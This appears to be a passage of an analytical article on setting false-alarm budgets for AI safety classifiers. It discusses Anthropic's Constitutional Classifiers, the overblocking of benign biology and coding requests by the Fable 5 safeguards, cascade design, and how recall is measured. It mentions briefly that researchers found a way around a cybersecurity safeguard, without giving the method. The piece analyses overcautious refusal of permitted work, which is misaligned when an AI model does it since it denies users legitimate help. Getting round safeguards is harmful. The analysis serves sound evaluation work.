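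Berlin, who works at Cisco AI Defense, argues that the false alarm rate is easier to keep checking than the rate of missed attacks, because attacks change quickly and are hard to list in advance, while harmless traffic is plentiful and comparatively stable. The evidence for that stability is weak. The fraud test split one dataset at random, so it could not show change over time, and Berlin concedes that a change in legitimate users' behaviour would shift the actual false alarm rate at every threshold.

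The argument from plenty is much stronger. To estimate a false alarm rate of $f$ to within a fraction $h$ of its value, Berlin's rule of thumb is that an operator needs about

$$n \approx \frac{4}{h^2 f}$$

harmless items. Estimating a rate of 0.1% to within a quarter of its value therefore takes 64,000 items, which the service with a million requests a day receives in about an hour and a half.

Recall is harder to measure from ordinary traffic than the false alarm rate is. If a classifier in that service flags 1% of harmless requests and catches 50 of the 100 harmful ones, the 50 it misses are among about 990,000 unflagged requests. A reviewer would have to read nearly 20,000 of these, on average, to find one. An operator can therefore keep the false alarm rate at the promised level by checking and correcting it, but this doesn't show how much new harm gets through.

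### What keeping to a budget requires

An operator needs to store recent harmless prompts from its own traffic. It has to keep the text as well as the scores, because rescoring the prompts with an updated model requires the text. Before releasing a new model, classifier or prompt format, it should rescore the stored prompts and reset the threshold if the false alarm rate has changed. It also has to replace old prompts regularly, or the set will gradually stop resembling the traffic.

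Between releases, the live flag rate gives a continuous estimate of the false alarm rate, but a wave of attacks can also raise the flag rate. Suppose the false alarm rate is 1%, recall is 50%, and 1% of traffic becomes harmful. The flag rate then rises to about 1.5%. Reviewers can check whether attacks caused the rise by labelling a random sample of alarms. If about a third are correct, the false alarm rate is still about 1%.

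Watching for any change in the distribution of scores is a less reliable substitute. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor that compares recent scores with stored ones. It detected 87% of artificial changes in traffic, but most of the new prompts were harmful, so it may have detected the increase in harmful prompts rather than a change in the harmless ones. The monitor's own false alarms became 5.4 times as common on traffic as varied as a live service's unless it was recalibrated.

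A fall in the flag rate needs investigating as much as a rise. It may mean that a probe has lost half its recall, as in the second Mistral case, or that a classifier has stopped returning valid scores. Leong limited three reasoning models to 16 tokens per answer, and none returned a valid score for any of 100 requests. If software treats an empty answer as a low score, a monitor that fails this way will appear to have no false alarms.

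Operators have to test recall separately, at the threshold currently in use, on harmful examples found or written since the last test. Otherwise a detector like the one Piet and colleagues left unchanged could stay within its false alarm budget for months while missing more and more jailbreaks.

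## Who sets the budget, and what deployed systems do

Companies that run guardrails set their own false alarm budgets, and Anthropic's documents show two ways to do this. For its classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic compared systems at a fixed flag rate. For Claude Fable 5, it started from the harm it did not want to miss and accepted far more false alarms.

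### From 0.38% to 0.05%

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype guardrail that resisted attackers well but refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An updated version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

For the 2026 successor, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that classifiers refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations, then compared how often attacks succeeded. This is in effect a Neyman-Pearson comparison, since it fixes the refusal rate on ordinary conversations and ranks classifiers by how much harm they catch. The cleanest version used about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work was never used in training. The best probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, which was better than a small external classifier and almost as good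 as one three times its size.

The researchers also compared four complete systems. Compute figures are relative to the older design, in which separate classifiers read the request and the answer.

| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Test queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
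| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is much better established than the gain in security. If the first two systems were equally robust and vulnerabilities turned up independently, chance alone would produce a gap at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The corresponding figure for the two cascades is about half. The production refusal rates also differ by a factor of two, although the researchers had calibrated the first two systems to the same rate on WildChat.

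Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. But Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the drop from that figure to 0.05% is about a third.

The 0.05% is also a flag rate. Anthropic's announcement calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. In a service with a million requests a day, it would mean 500 alarms. If 100 requests were harmful and the system caught them all, 400 of the alarms would be false, a false alarm rate of 0.04%. If 400 were harmful and all were caught, the false alarm rate would be 0.01%. When harm is rare, the flag rate is a good upper limit on the false alarm rate, but it gives no lower limit.

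### Where the budget applies in a cascade

A two-stage cascade refuses a request only if both stages flag it. If the first stage flags a share $f_1$ of harmless requests, and the second stage flags a share $f_2$ of those, the false alarm rate of the whole system is

$$f = f_1 \times f_2$$

Recall multiplies in the same way, so the whole system can never catch more than its first stage. In Anthropic's agent classifier, of the actions the first stage flagged, the second cleared about 95% of the harmless ones but also about 11% of the dangerous ones.

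The two thresholds therefore need different rules. The first stage should miss very few attacks, and the false alarm budget should apply to the final decision. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold in their two-stage cascade to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal testing. They set the second-stage classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone.

Computing cost still limits how much the first stage can escalate. In that cascade, the first classifier cost about a third as much per request as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Taking the cost of running the second classifier on everything as 1, the total was

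$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \approx 0.43$$

The first stage accounted for about 77% of this compute, so escalating fewer requests would have saved little. Replacing the first classifier with a probe saved much more, because a probe takes almost no compute to run. The new system escalated 5.5% of traffic and used about 0.055 units of compute on the same scale. This matches the eightfold reduction the researchers report.

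A first stage can also check for a subject instead of harm. Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI system whose first classifier checks only whether content relates to biology. This filter flags harmless biology by design, so the second stage has to distinguish students from attackers. All of the system's false alarms therefore affect people who ask about biology.

### A looser budget for Fable 5

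Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier raised an alarm, the request usually went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

That figure can't be compared directly with 0.05%, because a session may contain many requests. If a session has 20 requests and alarms are independent, a flag rate of 0.05% per request would affect about 1% of sessions. Under those assumptions, Fable 5 could have had up to five times the earlier system's flag rate, although it also covered more subjects.

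Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests it knows are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. This implies that Anthropic judged preventing one miss to be worth a great many false alarms. It also made each false alarm less disruptive by giving users an answer from another model.

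In June, the US government restricted access to the model after Amazon researchers reported a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model and brought it back on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would also flag more benign coding and debugging requests.

Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives some idea of the effect on programmers. The model scored 54.8% on Mercor's software engineering benchmark after its return, about 10 points less than in June. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%. If rerouted tasks succeeded at Opus 4.8's rate, the classifier would have had to reroute about half of all tasks to cause that drop. Either it interrupted coding work very often, or something else had also changed.

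Users, by contrast, pushed for fewer false alarms. Constantin (2026), in *'Access versus catastrophe'*, reports that benign requests set off the safeguards, that some sessions stopped mid-task, and that the overblocking became a running joke. In August, Anthropic updated the biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its testing.

### What changed in August

Anthropic achieved the August reduction by revising the classifier's constitution, the written rules for what it should allow, and retraining the classifier. The revised rules describe benign uses in more detail. Anthropic also consulted experts and created new training data from the revised rules. It mentions no separate change to the threshold.

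Anthropic gives no recall figure for either version. It says only that it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. It explains that the classifier became better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, and that the boundary moved so that more benign requests could pass. Better discrimination can reduce false alarms without lowering recall, but moving the boundary this way usually lowers it.

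Raising the invented classifier A's threshold to cut false alarms by 85%, from 5% to 0.75%, would lower its recall from 64% to 33%. There is no reason to think that Anthropic's classifier lost that much recall, but a fall in fallbacks doesn't rule it out. Anthropic could show whether recall fell by running both versions of the classifier on the same harmful requests and publishing the share each caught.

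The 85% figure is still evidence about the old classifier's accuracy. Anthropic still blocks dual-use work, so the remaining fallbacks include most of the requests it means to block. If the new classifier catches at least as many of those requests as the old one did, at most 15% of the old biology alarms were correct under the new policy, and the other 85% or more fell on requests that Anthropic now wants to allow.

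There is more evidence for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which came out in September, reports the shares of harmful requests caught and defensive coding blocked. Fable 5.1 reached the ceiling on the harmful set and blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, but still more than the less capable Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

Reporting both rates is clearly better than reporting fallbacks alone. The evidence on recall is still limited, because a perfect score on a test doesn't show how much the classifier could still miss. For a separate test of requests to find software vulnerabilities, Anthropic drew its examples from traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged, so the sample would not include harmful requests that the probes missed.

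Anthropic also uses different budgets for different models. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the classifiers on that model trigger 85% less often than those on Fable 5. This figure is separate from the August cut in biology fallbacks. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic had kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training. A missed harmful request does less damage if the model is less able to help an attacker, so a smaller safety margin makes sense.

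### Who gets the false alarms

An average of under 5% of sessions is a poor guide to what any one user experiences. In June, an unsigned test called *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* put 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects, to Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
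| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The overall block rate of 36% depends on which subjects were tested. A philosopher would have had no trouble with the model, but a biology teacher could hardly have used it. The samples are small, but the classifier blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, which would happen less than 4% of the time if the true block rate for that subject were 80% or less.

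Larger evaluations showed the same unevenness. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that about 8% of tasks in Artificial Analysis' main index went to Opus 4.8, while Vals AI, another testing company, saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. When Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure instead of letting Opus 4.8 answer, Fable 5's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

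Another safeguard in the original launch, which limited help with developing frontier AI, was expected to affect an even smaller share of traffic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's estimate of about 0.03%, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent no more traffic than others, the limits would affect at least 30% of their requests. They may well send more, which would lower that share. Anthropic had planned to weaken these answers without telling users, but reversed that plan within 48 hours. False alarms from hidden interventions are especially hard to correct, because users don't know to report them.

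False alarms can also be more common for speakers of some languages than others. *TWGuard* reports that fine-tuning a guardrail on Taiwanese data lowered the false alarm rate by 3.7 percentage points, or 94.9%, compared with the strongest existing guardrail it tested. This implies rates of about 0.2% for the fine-tuned guardrail and 3.9% for the existing one. A guardrail trained mainly on other varieties of Chinese can misread local slang, political terms, and words such as 媳婦, which usually means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often means "wife" elsewhere.

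### Budgets for groups and categories

Giving each group its own false alarm limit would address this, but it can substantially reduce recall. Suppose 2% of requests to the million-request service concern biology, including 80 of the 100 harmful requests. Scores have a mean of 4 for harmful requests, 2 for harmless biology requests, and 0 for other harmless requests, each with a standard deviation of 1.

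| | One threshold for everyone | A 1% limit for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless biology requests flagged | 27% | 1% |
| Other harmless requests flagged | 0.5% | 1% |
| False alarms a day | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Harmful requests caught, out of 100 | 92 | 49 |

Both policies use the same total budget. The group limits protect biologists, but they catch about half as much harm because they raise the threshold where most of the harm is. An operator could choose a limit in between, such as 10% for biology, or improve how well the classifier separates harmful biology requests from harmless ones.

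The operator can also find out more about the user. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified professionals more permissive biology safeguards. Someone with a confirmed laboratory job is probably less likely than an anonymous user to be planning an attack, so the same request can justify a different decision. Verification doesn't help a student with an ordinary biology question, who depends on changes to the general classifier like those in August.

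Limits can vary by type of request as well. In July, Anthropic published four categories of cybersecurity work for Fable 5:

- **Prohibited use**, such as developing ransomware. Anthropic aims to block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). Anthropic blocks this until it can better restrict access to trusted users.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction as part of the safety margin.
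- **Benign use**, such as debugging. Anthropic does not mean to block any of it and regards blocks as likely false positives.

These categories work like separate budgets, although Anthropic gives no numbers for them. A tester could measure the block rate in each category and compare it with the stated aim. A single average would mix high block rates that Anthropic wants with high ones it is trying to reduce.

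### What the user gets after an alarm

Anthropic notes that its agent classifier's 0.4% false alarm rate would be a serious problem for long tasks if each false alarm ended the session. A false alarm usually leads to only one retry, but when no human is available to step in, the system ends the process after repeated blocks.

The effect of a Fable 5 alarm also depended on the product. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests automatically. Developers using the API got a refusal unless they had turned on a fallback. On GPQA, letting Opus 4.8 answer the refused questions recovered nearly 38 percentage points.

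Fallback is less helpful when the task needs the stronger model. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. The tasks that triggered fallback may have been harder, so the gap is only a rough measure of what users lost.

Users may not notice an alarm that only prompts a review, so a developer that also runs monitors needs a separate false alarm budget for them, based on how many cases its staff can review.

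### Comparing published rates

Anthropic's published rates count different things and lead to different consequences.

| System | Published rate | What it counts | Effect of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | 0.38 points | Extra refusals in sampled conversations | Refusal |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, 2026 | 0.05% | Flags among all queries | Refusal |
| Claude Code auto mode | 0.4% | False alarms among employees' agent actions | Usually a retry |
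| Fable 5 at launch | Under 5% | Sessions with at least one fallback | Answer from a weaker model |

Meta reports Prompt Guard 2's recall at a 1% false alarm rate, but that rate is a test setting, and each operator who uses the model still chooses a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's cascade but don't report its flag or false alarm rates.

Existing AI rules may do little to make these rates comparable. According to Anthropic's Fable 5.1 system card, the company's compliance framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and deals with systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm. This focus gives developers more reason to report how well their safeguards stop misuse than how many harmless requests they block.

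An official standard for guardrails could resemble the NHS's limits on breast screening callbacks, which every screening service counts in the same way. It would have to specify whether to count requests or sessions, and require companies to report the false alarm rate separately for subjects such as biology. It would also need a common definition of harmless, or a company could lower its reported false alarm rate by adding more biology to the list of things it means to block.
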